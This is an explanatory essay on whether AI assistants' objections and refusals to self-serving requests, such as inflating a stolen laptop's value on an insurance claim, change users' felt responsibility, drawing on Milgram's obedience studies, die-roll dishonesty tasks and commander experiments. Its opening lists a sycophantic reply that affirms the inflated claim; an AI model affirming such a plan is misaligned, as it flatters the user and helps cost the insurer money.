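# Whether AI Pushback and Refusals Make Users Feel More Responsible for Their Choices

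## What the question means and how a sense of responsibility is measured

People use AI assistants, which are chatbots built on large language models, to draft letters, fill in forms and get advice on decisions. Some requests are self-serving, meaning that they would benefit the user at someone else's expense or by breaking a rule. An assistant may carry out such a request, question it or decline it. Questioning or declining may prevent harm, but it may also affect the user, who could come away feeling more responsible for the choice and its consequences, or could look for a tool that complies. Psychologists and economists have long studied how people lose a sense of responsibility, mostly in experiments on obedience, delegation and cheating. Very few researchers have asked users how responsible they felt after an AI refused them, so much of the answer has to be inferred from similar situations.

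An insurance claim shows what is at stake. A thief has taken a user's laptop, which was worth $900, and the user asks an assistant to write a claim that values it at $1,400. If the insurer pays, the user gains $500 that the policy does not owe them. The assistant could reply in four ways:

- It complies, writing the claim at $1,400 without comment.
- It writes the claim and affirms the plan, perhaps remarking that everyone rounds up a little. Researchers use the word sycophancy for an AI system's tendency to agree with or affirm users more than the facts warrant.
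- It asks where the figure comes from, or objects that it is false, but leaves the user free to go ahead. This is pushback.
- It declines to write the claim at that value. This is a refusal, even if the assistant offers to write an honest version at $900.

After any of these replies, the user can still claim $1,400 by typing the number by hand, asking a friend or pasting the request into another assistant, all of which count as switching. The insurer loses the same $500 however the user makes the claim.

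### Four things that "responsible" can mean

Felt responsibility is a person's own judgement of how much they are answerable for an outcome. Attributed responsibility is how much responsibility observers assign to the user, the assistant or its developer. The two can differ. For example, a user who sends an insurance claim may think of it as mostly the chatbot's work, while the insurer holds the user fully to account. *I just lost it! Fear and anger reduce the sense of agency*, a laboratory study of strong emotion, warns that feeling less responsible does not necessarily make a person less responsible.

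Observers also have to decide what kind of responsibility they are assigning. *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* distinguishes causing an event from being morally responsible for it. Moral responsibility also requires being able to act on moral choices and having had a duty in the matter. If a three-year-old breaks a plate in a gift shop, the child caused the damage, but nobody would hold the child morally responsible. They might hold the parent responsible instead. On this account, an AI assistant that writes "$1,400" is in roughly the child's position, but the user knows what the laptop was worth and can't be excused in the same way.

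The sense of agency is the more basic experience of causing an action and its effects. A user who types the false figure would probably have more of it than one who clicks "send" on a finished draft, even if both would admit that the claim is theirs. Moral cost is the discomfort of seeing oneself, or being seen, as having done wrong. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) treats it as one reason people pass up profitable lies.

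A person can have one of these without the others. A user might say "yes, I sent it", accept that they are answerable for the false figure, and still not feel guilty. A user might also feel guilty before deciding whether they are answerable. According to *Reconsidering the Differences Between Shame and Guilt*, believing that one caused a harm may be enough for a first pang of guilt, before any judgement about whether one intended the harm or could have avoided it.

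People can also accept responsibility without it much affecting what they plan to do. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes a study of self-driving cars in which respondents said overall that they accepted responsibility when operating one, but their sense of agency did not significantly affect whether they intended to take back control if something went wrong. The article borrows a forward-looking idea of responsibility from the philosopher Hans Jonas, which is to think critically about what one's actions may do to oneself and others. Most rating scales instead measure responsibility for an outcome that has already happened. An assistant objects before the claim goes out, so its objection could prompt forethought without changing how the user later answers such a scale.

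A sense of ownership over a piece of work is similar to felt responsibility and easily confused with it. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) gave 24 people short writing tasks with a normal chatbot and with six versions that made them work harder, including one that replied only with questions. All six increased the participants' sense that the text was theirs, along with the workload and the time taken. *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) surveyed people who were mostly heavy users of AI tools, and they tied ownership to who had led the process. These findings make it plausible that users feel more invested when a chatbot demands more of them, but they do not establish that users feel more answerable for how the text affects other people. For example, a user could take pride in a well-written insurance claim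 and still not feel responsible for the extra $500 it costs the insurer.

### Ratings, time estimates and amends

The obvious way to measure felt responsibility is to ask people about it. Researchers can ask for a percentage from 0 to 100, or for agreement or disagreement with a statement. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), which concerns AI help for people reporting illegal content online, uses a seven-point item on whether users "felt responsible for the outcomes" of their decisions. Separate items ask whether they felt in control and whether they felt they were just following the AI's suggestions. Measuring these separately is good practice because a user might feel in control of a decision without accepting responsibility for its consequences.

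Ratings of responsibility have several weaknesses. People like to think well of themselves, which can bias what they report about their own part in events. *The Moralizing Effect* notes that ordinary speakers often use "guilty" and "responsible" as synonyms, so a low score could mean "I did not do it" or "I did it and do not feel bad". If users must split 100 points between themselves and the assistant, every point they give the assistant lowers their own score, whereas separate scales would let them take 90 and give the assistant 40. An objection from the assistant may also teach users which answer sounds decent, which would raise their ratings even if they felt no more responsible.

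Worries about self-report led researchers to an indirect measure of the sense of agency called intentional binding. It relies on the idea that the gap between a voluntary action and its effect seems shorter than it is. In *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020) had participants press one of two keys, labelled "SHOCK" and "NO SHOCK", to decide whether another participant received a painful shock. A tone followed the key press after 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds, and the participants estimated the delay on a scale from 1 to 1,000. Shorter estimates counted as a stronger sense of agency. The differences in such experiments are usually tens of milliseconds, far too small for participants to adjust their answers to flatter themselves. The researchers asked about responsibility separately, with a rating for the whole episode.

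It is doubtful that intentional binding measures the sense of agency. Dewey and Knoblich (2014), in *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency Measure the Same Thing?*, tested 78 people and found the usual shortening of perceived time, but its size did not correlate with how confident people were that their key presses had produced the tones. Gutzeit, Weller and colleagues (2023), in *Intentional Binding*, addressed a problem with many earlier experiments, which had compared acting with merely watching or listening, so any effect might come from moving rather than from feeling in charge. They had people press a button in both conditions and then watch a shape change colour. In one condition the colours had already been changing at random, so the last change looked as if it would have happened anyway. Participants felt responsible for the colour change only in the other condition,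 yet their time estimates did not differ between the two.

Other work supports the same conclusion. *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action*, a virtual-reality study, reports equal binding with and without an intentional action when the sights and sounds matched. A 2024 article is titled *No evidence in favor of the existence of "intentional" binding*, though it acknowledges that the measure is still widely used. A binding result is therefore weak evidence about agency and even weaker evidence about felt responsibility. The measure also suits the laptop case poorly because the insurer pays long after the click.

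Willingness to apologise or make amends is closer to what people ordinarily mean by taking responsibility. The user might correct the claim, confess to the insurer or return the $500, and a researcher could record how much the user gives up to do so. But people also apologise out of politeness or because they expect to be caught, and some who feel fully responsible stay silent because confessing is expensive. The measure also requires a harm that someone can still repair, so it doesn't work when the assistant's refusal ends the matter.

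### The die-roll task

Much of the research on dishonesty measures what people do, not how they feel. Its standard tool is the die-roll task, which Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008) introduced in *Lies in Disguise*. A participant rolls a die in private, reports the number and is paid according to the report. Researchers can't show that any one person lied, but they can detect lying in a group by comparing its reports with the distribution expected from honest reporting.

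Suppose 600 people each roll once and earn $1 per point. If everyone is honest, each number comes up about 100 times and the average payment is close to $3.50. Now suppose the reports average $4.24. Participants could have overclaimed by at most $2.50 each on average, and they overclaimed by $0.74, which is about 30 percent of the maximum:

(4.24 − 3.50) / (6.00 − 3.50) ≈ 0.30

*The Truth About Lies* (Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, 2019) combined 565 experiments on dishonesty and found the same 30 percent average across those that used die-roll tasks. The paper also reports signs of publication bias, and correcting for it gave a somewhat lower figure.

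Researchers can't tell from the average how many people lied, because a few large lies and many small ones can produce the same average. Instead, they look at how many people report the lowest number, which nobody has a financial reason to report falsely. If 600 people each roll a die, about 100 should roll a 1. If only 48 report a 1, then about 52 of those 100 reported a higher number. This suggests that roughly half the group would lie, though that is an upper bound because people who roll a 1 have the most to gain from lying.

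Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi used the same logic on 389 students in Zurich. Their die paid 1 to 5 Swiss francs for the numbers 1 to 5 and nothing for a 6. Only 6.4 percent of the students reported a 6, where honest reporting would give 16.7 percent. Multiplying this share by six gives an estimate that 39 percent were honest. Another 35 percent reported a 5, from which the researchers calculated that at most 22 percent were lying to get the maximum. But 27 percent reported a 4, also well above 16.7 percent, so some students evidently lied and still claimed a franc less than they could have. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi suggest that these students wanted to keep a favourable view of themselves, which is an example of moral cost.

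Later versions often repeat the roll. Köbis and colleagues used ten rolls and paid one cent per point, so an honest participant would expect about 35 cents and one who reported all sixes would get 60. They found more cheating when people could give a machine a vague goal instead of reporting the numbers themselves. The payments are tiny compared with $500, but behaviour in the task predicts some conduct outside the laboratory, including fare-dodging and deceptive sales practices.

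The die-roll task cannot show why someone was honest. In the Zurich experiments, 111 students took part at least twice, and the share reporting one of the two best-paid numbers rose from 52 percent to 77 percent, although the students were just as answerable the second time. The researchers did not ask how responsible they felt, but a simpler explanation than a weaker sense of responsibility is that they had learned that lying had no consequences. When the researchers removed the die and let 34 students choose any payment from 0 to 5 francs, five still took less than the maximum, although honesty no longer required it. Fear of exposure also matters. Gerlach and colleagues found less lying in experiments where researchers could trace individual behaviour.

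A user who cuts the laptop claim to $900 after the assistant objects would be just as hard to interpret. The objection may have made the user feel responsible, but the user may equally have decided that the insurer would spot the false figure, or found the process tiresome. A user might also feel entirely responsible and send the $1,400 claim anyway. A change in honesty is worth knowing about in its own right, but researchers can connect it to responsibility only if they also ask users how responsible they feel.

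### Three claims in one question

The idea that pushback and refusals "restore" responsibility bundles together three claims, and each calls for its own comparison.

One claim is that people who act through an intermediary, or on an adviser's word, already feel less responsible than people who act alone. The extreme case in the obedience literature is what the psychologist Stanley Milgram called the agentic state, in which people see themselves as instruments of another person's will. To test this claim in the laptop example, a researcher would compare users who write the inflated description themselves with users whose assistant writes it on request, and perhaps with users whose assistant tells them the plan is fine.

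A further claim is that pushback or refusal makes users feel more responsible than they would if the assistant complied. Pushback and refusal need separate tests because they leave the user in different positions. After an objection, the user can still tell the assistant to go ahead, but does so knowing what is wrong with the request. After a refusal, the user has to give up or find another way, and may think more about their annoyance with the chatbot than about the insurer.

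The remaining hypothesis is that any increase in felt responsibility persists when users can take a refused request elsewhere. Users can do this at home, but not in a study that offers only one assistant and ends the session after it refuses. A test would have to let them do so and then ask how responsible they feel for the claim they finally send.

Pushback can "restore" a sense of responsibility only if using the assistant had lowered it. Suppose users rate their responsibility at 80 out of 100 when they write the claim by hand, 60 when the assistant complies and 80 when it objects. The objection has then restored the lost responsibility. If the ratings are 80, 80 and 90, nothing was lost, and the objection has made users feel more responsible than they would have felt acting alone. In both cases, users feel more responsible when the assistant objects than when it complies, but only the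 first would show that assistants had been reducing responsibility and that pushback can reverse the loss.

Any such study also has to account for people who drop out of the comparison. For example, if half of users would rate their responsibility for the inflated claim at 90 and half at 50, the average would be 70. If a refusal persuades the higher-rating half to abandon the claim, and the researcher asks only those who went ahead, the average is 50. The refusal then seems to have lowered felt responsibility, although nobody's feelings have changed. Asking everyone straight after the assistant's reply, before they decide what to do, would avoid this error.

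## Obeying orders and the loss of felt responsibility

The best-known evidence that people feel less responsible when they act for someone else comes from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, which he ran in 1961 and 1962, mostly at Yale University. *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) describes the first version. Forty men from the New Haven area, including postal clerks, teachers, salesmen and labourers, volunteered for what they thought was a study of memory. Each man met an experimenter in a grey technician's coat and a mild-mannered accountant who posed as another volunteer but worked for Milgram. A rigged draw always made the real participant the "teacher" and the accountant the "learner".

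The experimenter strapped the learner into a chair in the next room and attached an electrode to his wrist. The teacher sat at a machine with 30 switches, running from 15 to 450 volts. He tested the learner on pairs of words and had to shock him for every wrong answer, moving up one switch each time. The shocks were fake, but the teacher had felt a real one of 45 volts, and nearly all the participants believed the shocks were real. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering. Whenever the teacher balked, the experimenter worked through four prompts, from "Please continue" up to "You have no other choice, you must go on". He ended the session early only if the teacher still refused after the fourth.

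Nobody stopped before 300 volts, and 26 of the 40 men (65 percent) went all the way to 450. Yale students who had read a description of the experiment predicted that about 1 percent would. Many of the men sweated, trembled and stuttered, and 14 laughed nervously. Later researchers found similar levels of obedience. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Obedience Experiments at 50*, the psychologist Thomas Blass gives average rates of 61 percent for American studies and 66 percent for studies elsewhere, with no change over the years.

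However, Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment, and many produced far less obedience. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined the 21 versions in which going to 450 volts meant obeying the experimenter. Of 740 participants, 323 (43.6 percent) went to 450 volts. The rate ranged from 1 in 40 to 37 in 40 across versions, and a good theory of obedience has to explain that variation.

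### Milgram's theory of the agentic state

Milgram explained his results with the agentic state. His argument has four steps:

1. People enter a situation expecting someone to be in charge, and they recognise that person as a legitimate authority there.
2. They come to see themselves as carrying out the authority's wishes. They feel responsible to the authority for doing the job well, but they don't feel responsible for what the authority tells them to do.
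3. Conscience restrains actions that people regard as their own, so it has little hold over actions that they attribute to someone else.
4. They therefore carry on, even with things they would never do unprompted.

Milgram took the participants' distress as a sign that the change was often incomplete. He called this distress strain, and he thought people had ways of easing it, such as playing down the harm. He also listed "binding factors" that made it hard to leave, including politeness, the promise to help, and the awkwardness of admitting that the earlier shocks had been wrong. If B stands for the binding factors, s for strain and r for whatever eases it, then people obey when

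B > s − r

Milgram's explanation is difficult to test because he had no independent measure of any of its three quantities, so he could attribute any act of obedience to strong binding factors and any refusal to strong strain.

Some differences between versions fit the theory. In the figures Haslam and colleagues compiled, 9 of 40 participants went to 450 volts when the experimenter left the room, and only 1 of 40 did when participants could choose the shock level themselves. When participants only read out the words while someone else worked the switches, 37 of 40 stayed to the end. Milgram thought these people felt doubly absolved, since an authority had approved the shocks and someone else had delivered them. But other explanations are possible. For example, people who can choose the shock level have no reason to pick 450 volts, however responsible they feel.

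The effect of the learner's distance is harder for the theory to explain. Obedience fell to 40 percent when the learner sat in the same room and to 30 percent when the teacher had to hold the learner's hand against a metal plate, although the authority and the orders stayed the same. If participants had already handed responsibility for the shocks to the experimenter, it isn't obvious why being closer to the victim should matter so much. Milgram answered that closeness increases strain. That may be true, but it means that something other than the agentic state explains much of the effect.

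### How participants divided responsibility

Some participants behaved as the theory predicts. Milgram's *The Perils of Obedience* describes a man who asked whether the experimenter accepted all responsibility, was told that he did, and continued to 450 volts. A woman who refused to continue told the experimenter that she did not want to be responsible if anything happened to the learner.

Milgram also collected numbers. After the session he asked participants to divide 100 percent of the responsibility for the learner's suffering among the experimenter, themselves and the learner. The average shares were:

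| | Experimenter | Participant | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient participants | 38.4% | 36.3% | 25.3% |
| Defiant participants | 38.8% | 48.4% | 12.8% |

Obedient participants took about 12 percentage points less responsibility than defiant ones. Under Milgram's theory of the agentic state, they should have shifted that responsibility to the experimenter, but both groups gave the experimenter almost exactly the same share. Obedient participants instead put more of the blame on the learner, whose wrong answers had set off the shocks. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) still defends a version of the agentic state, and suggests that it includes a belief that the learner is entirely responsible for the mistakes. This fits the figures better than Milgram's account, but it also changes the theory to suit them.

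The ratings are weak evidence for either version. Participants gave them after the shocks were over, when those who had obeyed had a lot to justify. Some may have blamed themselves more than they had while giving the shocks, and others may have been looking for an excuse. Grzyb and Dolinski point out that participants may have thought quite differently about the experimenter's responsibility while he was telling them to go on. The defiant participants were also judging different conduct, because they had given fewer shocks and had ended the session themselves. Their higher ratings could as easily be a result of refusing as a cause of it.

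Participants' interview answers raise similar problems. *Just following orders?*, a study of Milgram's archived recordings, found that participants stressed their obedience when the interviewer pushed them to account for what they had done. "I was told to" is a natural reply to someone who seems to be asking for a justification, so it may show little about how a person felt when pressing the switches.

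### Measuring the sense of agency under orders

*Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain* (Caspar, Christensen and colleagues, 2016) avoided some of these problems by taking measurements while people were following orders. Women worked in pairs and took turns as agent and victim, so each knew what the other would go through. The agent pressed one of two keys, one of which took a small sum of money from the victim and, for some pairs, also gave her a painful shock. In some rounds the agent chose freely, and in others the experimenter told her which key to press. The researchers measured intentional binding in both kinds of round.

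The women judged the delay between key press and tone to be longer when they were following orders, which suggests a weaker sense of agency. In a second experiment, the brain's electrical response to the tone was also smaller under orders. Participants in such experiments also tend to rate themselves as less responsible for ordered actions. Unlike Milgram's ratings, these results come from the same people acting with and without orders, and the harm was real, though mild.

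It is unclear how much the time estimates add, given the doubts about whether intentional binding measures agency at all. The ratings of responsibility are therefore more useful here, although participants may have given answers that excuse them. The comparison also has a confound, because an experimenter who tells participants which key to press both exerts authority and leaves them nothing to decide. Having no choice might weaken their sense of agency even if the instruction came from someone with no authority.

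People also seem to differ in how much orders affect them. *The Obedient Mind and the Volitional Brain* (Caspar, Beyer and colleagues, 2021) used brain imaging during a similar task and linked a better-preserved sense of agency under orders to activity in the medial frontal part of the brain. The 2020 study of military training suggests that experience matters too. Senior officer cadets seemed to have a stronger sense of agency than soldiers of lower rank, perhaps because officers learn to answer for their decisions. But the study compared different groups and did not follow the same soldiers through training, so the army may instead select people who already have a stronger sense of agency as officers.

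### Whether feeling responsible makes people stop

Even if orders do reduce felt responsibility, that may not be why people obey. Some of the best evidence on this comes from the psychologist Jerry Burger, who repeated part of Milgram's experiment in a study published in 2009. In most of Milgram's later versions, the learner first protested strongly at 150 volts. Burger stopped there for ethical reasons. He chose that point because 79 percent of the people who had gone past it in Milgram's study had continued to the end. He found that 70 percent were willing to go on after the protest, compared with 82.5 percent in Milgram's version.

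Burger, Girgis and Manning then analysed what participants had said during the session and the debriefing. *Rethinking Milgram's obedience studies* (Jarrett, 2011) reports that people who expressed a sense of responsibility for their actions were the least likely to continue. Participants who worried about the learner needed more prompting but were just as likely to press the 150-volt switch. Burger, writing in The Psychologist, lists four features that made it hard to refuse: missing or diffused responsibility, the small steps between shocks, the unfamiliar situation and the lack of time to think.

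This links responsibility to behaviour more directly than anything in Milgram's own data, but it is only a correlation, and the direction of causation is unclear. A participant who has decided to quit needs a reason to give the experimenter. "I'm the one doing this to him" is a good reason, and the participant might come up with it only after making the decision.

Tilker ran a better test in *Socially Responsible Behavior as a Function of Observer Responsibility and Victim Feedback*, varying how responsible people were and observing what they did. In a task modelled on Milgram's, participants watched someone else give a learner shocks. They had no, ambiguous or total responsibility for the learner's well-being, and received different amounts of feedback about the learner's suffering. They interfered most when they had total responsibility and the most feedback. The experiment was small, with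 nine groups of five people. Telling people that the learner's welfare is entirely up to them also gives them permission to intervene, so they may have acted because they felt entitled to.

Grzyb and Dolinski noticed that Milgram's "teacher" doesn't teach anything and is really an examiner. A person who had taught the learner might feel partly responsible for the learner's mistakes and so be less willing to punish them. In their study in Poland, 40 participants took the usual role, while another 40 first spent about eight minutes teaching the learner pairs of syllables. The experimenter then ordered all 80 to give up to ten shocks, ending at 150 volts.

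Four of the 40 examiners (10 percent) and nine of the 40 teachers (22.5 percent) refused at some point, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). The estimated odds of refusing were 2.6 times as high for teachers, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.73 to 9.32, so the data are compatible with no effect or with a very large one. The researchers' Bayesian analysis leaned towards no difference. But the experimenter had to prompt the teachers more often (p = 0.025), which suggests they were more reluctant.

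Grzyb and Dolinski did not ask participants how responsible they felt. Eight minutes of working together might have made the teachers like the learner more without making them feel responsible. The researchers reply that, in other experiments, participants who had spent time with the learner beforehand were no less obedient, but they accept that ruling out liking as the explanation would take another experiment in which the two people first do something unrelated together.

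### Other explanations for obedience

The main rival to the agentic state is engaged followership, a theory from the psychologists Stephen Reicher and Alex Haslam (not the Haslam of *Meta-Milgram*). They argue that participants continued because they identified with the experimenter and believed in the science. On this view, obedient participants kept their own judgement. They thought they were helping with something worthwhile, and they could feel responsible for the shocks while thinking them justified.

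The prompts offer some support for this. In Burger's study, the more a prompt sounded like an order, the less well it worked, and everyone who heard the fourth prompt, that they had no choice, refused. The second prompt, by contrast, appeals to the needs of the experiment. But this pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because only the most reluctant participants, those who had resisted the first three prompts, heard the fourth. Grzyb and Dolinski add that the fourth prompt contradicted an earlier promise that participants could leave whenever they liked. *Obedience without orders* objects that social psychologists define obedience too narrowly when they limit it to responses to direct commands. A polite request from the person in charge may be enough to make most people obey.

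Reicher and Haslam also had experts and students read descriptions of the versions of Milgram's experiment and estimate how much participants would have identified with the experimenter and with the learner. Obedience was higher in versions where they expected participants to identify more with the experimenter. But Grzyb and Dolinski note that for one of the versions with the highest obedience, the experts expected participants to identify more with the learner. They also cite a recent experiment in which obedience was just as high when the researchers presented the task as a commercial marketing test, a result that devotion to science does not easily explain.

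In their 2014 synthesis, Haslam and colleagues found that obedience depended most on whether anybody told participants to increase the shocks. FORRT's *Obedience to Authority*, an open textbook chapter, incorrectly says that the legitimacy of the science had the strongest effect and that the synthesis therefore supports engaged followership. Moving the experiment from Yale to a dingy office in Bridgeport made no reliable difference once the researchers had allowed for other features. Participants were, if anything, more obedient when another apparent volunteer took over from the experimenter, though the researchers warn that this result may be unreliable. Of the 14 features they examined, 8 had an independent effect, some concerning the experimenter and others the learner, and they doubted that any single account could cover them all.

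A simpler possibility is that people found it too embarrassing to refuse. Russell and Künstler, whose work Grzyb and Dolinski describe, argue that many participants wanted to stop but dreaded a confrontation with the experimenter. Obedience averaged about 11 percent where people could stop without a confrontation and about 55 percent where they could not. But where they could, there also tended to be nobody pressing them to give the next shock, so the difference could reflect the absence of orders as much as the absence of embarrassment. If Russell and Künstler are right, though, a person can feel entirely responsible for hurting the learner and still continue, because stopping would mean confronting the experimenter.

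Interviews recorded right after the sessions suggest another explanation. In *Explaining Milgram*, Turowetz and Hollander report that 33 of 46 obedient participants (72 percent) said the learner was not really being harmed. Some participants also said they were keeping to an agreement they had made. *The Psychologist* contrasts these interviews with the survey that supporters of engaged followership rely on, in which participants expressed pride in contributing to science. Milgram mailed that survey weeks or months later, after telling participants what the experiment was about.

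The claim that the learner was unharmed seems inconsistent with other answers. In Milgram's first version, participants rated the pain of the last shocks at 13.4 out of 14 on average. They may have separated pain from harm, since the experimenter had assured them that the shocks caused no permanent damage. If so, they had little to feel responsible for, and a low rating of their own responsibility would reflect that belief and would not be evidence for or against the agentic state. They may equally have decided afterwards that the learner was unharmed in order to feel better.

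### When someone else refuses

In one version of Milgram's experiment, the participant worked alongside two other "teachers", both actors. One actor read out the words, the other said whether the answers were right, and the participant gave the shocks. At 150 volts, after the learner's first strong protest, one actor refused to go on and sat down elsewhere in the room. The other did the same after 210 volts. The experimenter told the participant to continue alone. Four of 40 participants (10 percent) went to 450 volts, compared with more than 60 percent in the standard version. Milgram considered this the most effective way he had found to undermine the experimenter's authority.

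He offered seven possible reasons, and responsibility was one of them. While three people shared the work they also shared the responsibility, and each refusal left more of it with the participant. His other reasons had to do with making refusal easier or more attractive:

- The actors gave participants the idea of refusing.
- They made refusal look like a normal thing to do.
- They confirmed the suspicion that the shocks were wrong.
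- They stayed in the room, so anyone who continued had a disapproving audience.
- Nothing bad happened to them when they refused.
- The experimenter's failure to control them made him look weaker.

The participants' comments mostly fit these other reasons. One said he had not thought of stopping until the others did, and another had not wanted to look callous in front of them. Most of those who refused denied that the actors had been decisive. Milgram doesn't quote anyone who said the refusals made him feel more responsible, although people may not be good at noticing such a change in themselves.

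Burger's 2009 study included a similar test and found a much weaker result. An actor playing a fellow teacher began giving the shocks and refused to continue after 90 volts, and the experimenter then asked the participant to take over. Of 30 participants, 63 percent were willing to go on past 150 volts, compared with 70 percent of the 40 who had seen nobody refuse. The difference was not statistically significant. Because the groups were small, a rough 95 percent interval for the difference runs from a drop of about 29 percentage points to a rise of about 16. Burger's result is therefore consistent with a moderate effect, but not with one as large as Milgram's.

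Several differences between the two experiments could explain this. Burger's participants saw only one person refuse, and a single refusal is easier to dismiss as an oddity. That person also quit before the learner had asked to be let out, when participants had less reason to agree with him. Burger ended the session at 150 volts, the point at which the first of Milgram's actors refused. Some of Burger's participants might have stopped later if the session had continued.

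Burger's result also counts somewhat against the idea that refusals work by concentrating responsibility. His participants took over the whole job from someone who had declined to do it, which left only the experimenter to share the blame. If that were enough to make people stop, many more of them should have stopped. Milgram's participants were also left alone with the job, but they had watched two people object while the victim begged to be released. The extra social support more likely explains the difference. This is an inference, since neither researcher measured how responsible participants felt before and after the refusal.

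A refusal by someone in authority had an even stronger effect. In another version, two experimenters ran the session together until the learner protested at 150 volts. One then told the participant to stop while the other told him to continue. Milgram reported that none of the 20 participants went to the end. One had already quit, 18 stopped as soon as the experimenters disagreed, and one stopped a step later. The first part of the session ended at 150 volts, and Haslam and colleagues count four of the 20 as obedient because they used the second part. By either count, far fewer people obeyed than in the standard version.

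Participants who stopped when the two experimenters disagreed were still doing what one of them had told them to do, so their stopping doesn't show that the disagreement restored their sense of responsibility. Some tried to find out which experimenter was in charge, and they seem to have been looking for someone to follow rather than acting independently. Participants could also stop without a confrontation, because one experimenter was already arguing with the other.

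The effect of an objection depends heavily on who makes it and from what position. In a related version, one of two experimenters took the learner's place and at 150 volts demanded to be released, while his colleague ordered the participant to continue. His protests had no more effect than an ordinary learner's, and 13 of the 20 participants went to 450 volts. Although he was still an experimenter, most participants obeyed his colleague at the desk once he was strapped into the chair.

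In every version where a refusal worked, it also took pressure off the participant, who was under orders and often wanted to stop. An AI assistant that declines a self-serving request opposes what the user wants, so its refusal doesn't relieve the user in this way.

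## Giving orders and the responsibility of the person in charge

Milgram's findings are hard to apply to AI assistants mainly because his participants took orders, whereas a user gives them. The user who asks for a $1,400 insurance claim has chosen the goal, will keep the extra $500 and can drop the idea at any time. Economists would call the user the principal, who gives the instruction, and the assistant the agent, which carries it out. In Milgram's laboratory, the experimenter was the principal. The agentic state concerns people who act on someone else's wishes, so it can't explain why a principal would feel less responsible.

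Users sometimes resemble subordinates, mainly when they follow a system's advice. If the user asks what the laptop was worth and copies the assistant's figure into the claim, the user is carrying out a decision the assistant supplied. *Rethinking personhood and agency* warns that people may treat a navigation system or a diagnostic tool as the real decider and follow it uncritically. *Robots in the moral loop* cites an earlier experiment which found that robots in positions of authority could obtain about as much obedience as humans. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), military cadets playing drone operators reported less responsibility when they worked with an AI. Milgram's work is a better guide to these cases, but self-serving requests usually start with the user, so research on people who give orders is more relevant to them.

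### How responsible people feel for their orders

In *Only giving orders*, Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018) asked whether responsibility passes from the person who obeys to the person who commands, or disappears. They recruited 36 women in groups of three, who took turns as commander, agent and victim. The agent pressed one of two keys, one of which gave the victim a painful shock. In 60 rounds the agent chose the key herself and earned 5 cents for each shock, while the commander watched. In another 60 the commander stood beside her and told her which key to press, and both earned 5 cents per shock. The researchers measured intentional binding in the commander and the agent, using delays that averaged 500 milliseconds. Afterwards the participants rated how responsible they had felt in each role.

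| Role | Felt responsibility | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Agent choosing freely | 89% | 437 ms |
| Commander giving orders | 81.5% | 477 ms |
| Agent following orders | 41% | 487 ms |

The ratings suggest that responsibility stayed with whoever made the decision. Commanders rated themselves almost as responsible as free agents, the women who chose and pressed the key themselves, and the difference was not statistically significant. But commanders' time estimates were significantly longer than those of free agents, which would mean a weaker sense of agency. Their estimates were practically the same as when they watched someone else decide (475 milliseconds).

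Caspar and colleagues suspect that commanders knew they ought to feel responsible and answered accordingly. Users of an AI assistant might do the same. But commanders also gave some low ratings in a second experiment, so they weren't always giving the answer they thought they should. A more mundane explanation is that the time estimates depend on moving one's own hand, whereas the commanders had only spoken and were judging the delay after another woman's key press. The two measures may also accurately capture different things, since a person can accept that a shock was her doing without physically feeling that she caused it. Given the doubts about intentional binding, the ratings are again the better guide.

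The ratings are imprecise, however. The 95 percent confidence interval for the commanders' rating ran from 72 to 91 percent, which is consistent with a modest loss of responsibility. The researchers analysed only 35 participants, all women and most in their early twenties. They left men out so that gender would not affect how people gave and took orders. The participants also knew they would each play all three roles, which may have made each role feel less serious.

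In the second experiment, with 33 other women, commanders pressed a key to send an order to the agent's screen, so both now used their hands. Commanders rated their responsibility at 90 percent when the agent had to obey. The rating fell to 64 percent when the order on the screen had only an even chance of matching the commander's choice, and to 42 percent when the agent was free to ignore the order. The commanders' time estimates did not differ significantly across the three conditions. Agents rated their own responsibility at 83 percent when they were free to ignore the order and 37 percent when they had to obey.

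The fall from 90 to 42 percent matters for AI assistants because an assistant that can refuse is somewhat like an agent who can disobey. If users know that an assistant turns down bad requests, they may take its compliance as approval and feel less responsible for going ahead. But the experiment is weak evidence for this, because the researchers also changed the payments. When agents could disobey, only the agents earned money from the shocks, so commanders may have felt less responsible because they had nothing to gain. Commanders were also rating a set of rounds in which some of the shocks went against their orders.

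*Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2022) reports similar ratings from a group that included men. Participants lay in a brain scanner and sent orders to either a person or a mechanical device, which pressed the button. They rated their responsibility at 81 percent when commanding the person, 82 percent when commanding the device, and 56 percent when relaying the experimenter's orders. In a second study, the sense of agency did not differ between commanders and intermediaries, so the indirect measure again did not show the difference found in the ratings.

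People who direct an obedient agent therefore report feeling about as responsible as people who act alone. If the same is true of people who use AI assistants, they may lose little of their sense of responsibility, which would leave little for pushback to restore. However, these commanders gave a separate order for each shock and could see the victim or her hand. A user who gives an assistant one loose instruction and never meets anyone from the insurance company may feel much further from the harm.

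### Shifting blame by delegating

A principal who feels responsible may still gain by acting through someone else, because other people may blame the principal less. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, measured this with students in Zurich in groups of four. Player A could split 20 points fairly, with 5 each, or unfairly, with 9 each for A and player B and 1 for each of two receivers. In some sessions, A could instead hand the choice to B, who had to make it. One receiver, picked at random, could then spend a point to take up to 7 points in total from the others.

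Receivers took an average of 4.27 points from A for choosing the unfair split. When A delegated and B chose it, receivers took only 1.31 points from A and 3.96 from B. Many players seem to have expected this, since 56 percent of those in A's position delegated when receivers could punish, compared with 17 percent when they couldn't. Delegating was the most profitable choice, worth an expected 5.93 points after punishment, compared with 4.80 for the fair split and 4.73 for the unfair one. In a version with ten rounds, receivers didn't learn to punish delegators more, and delegation became more common.

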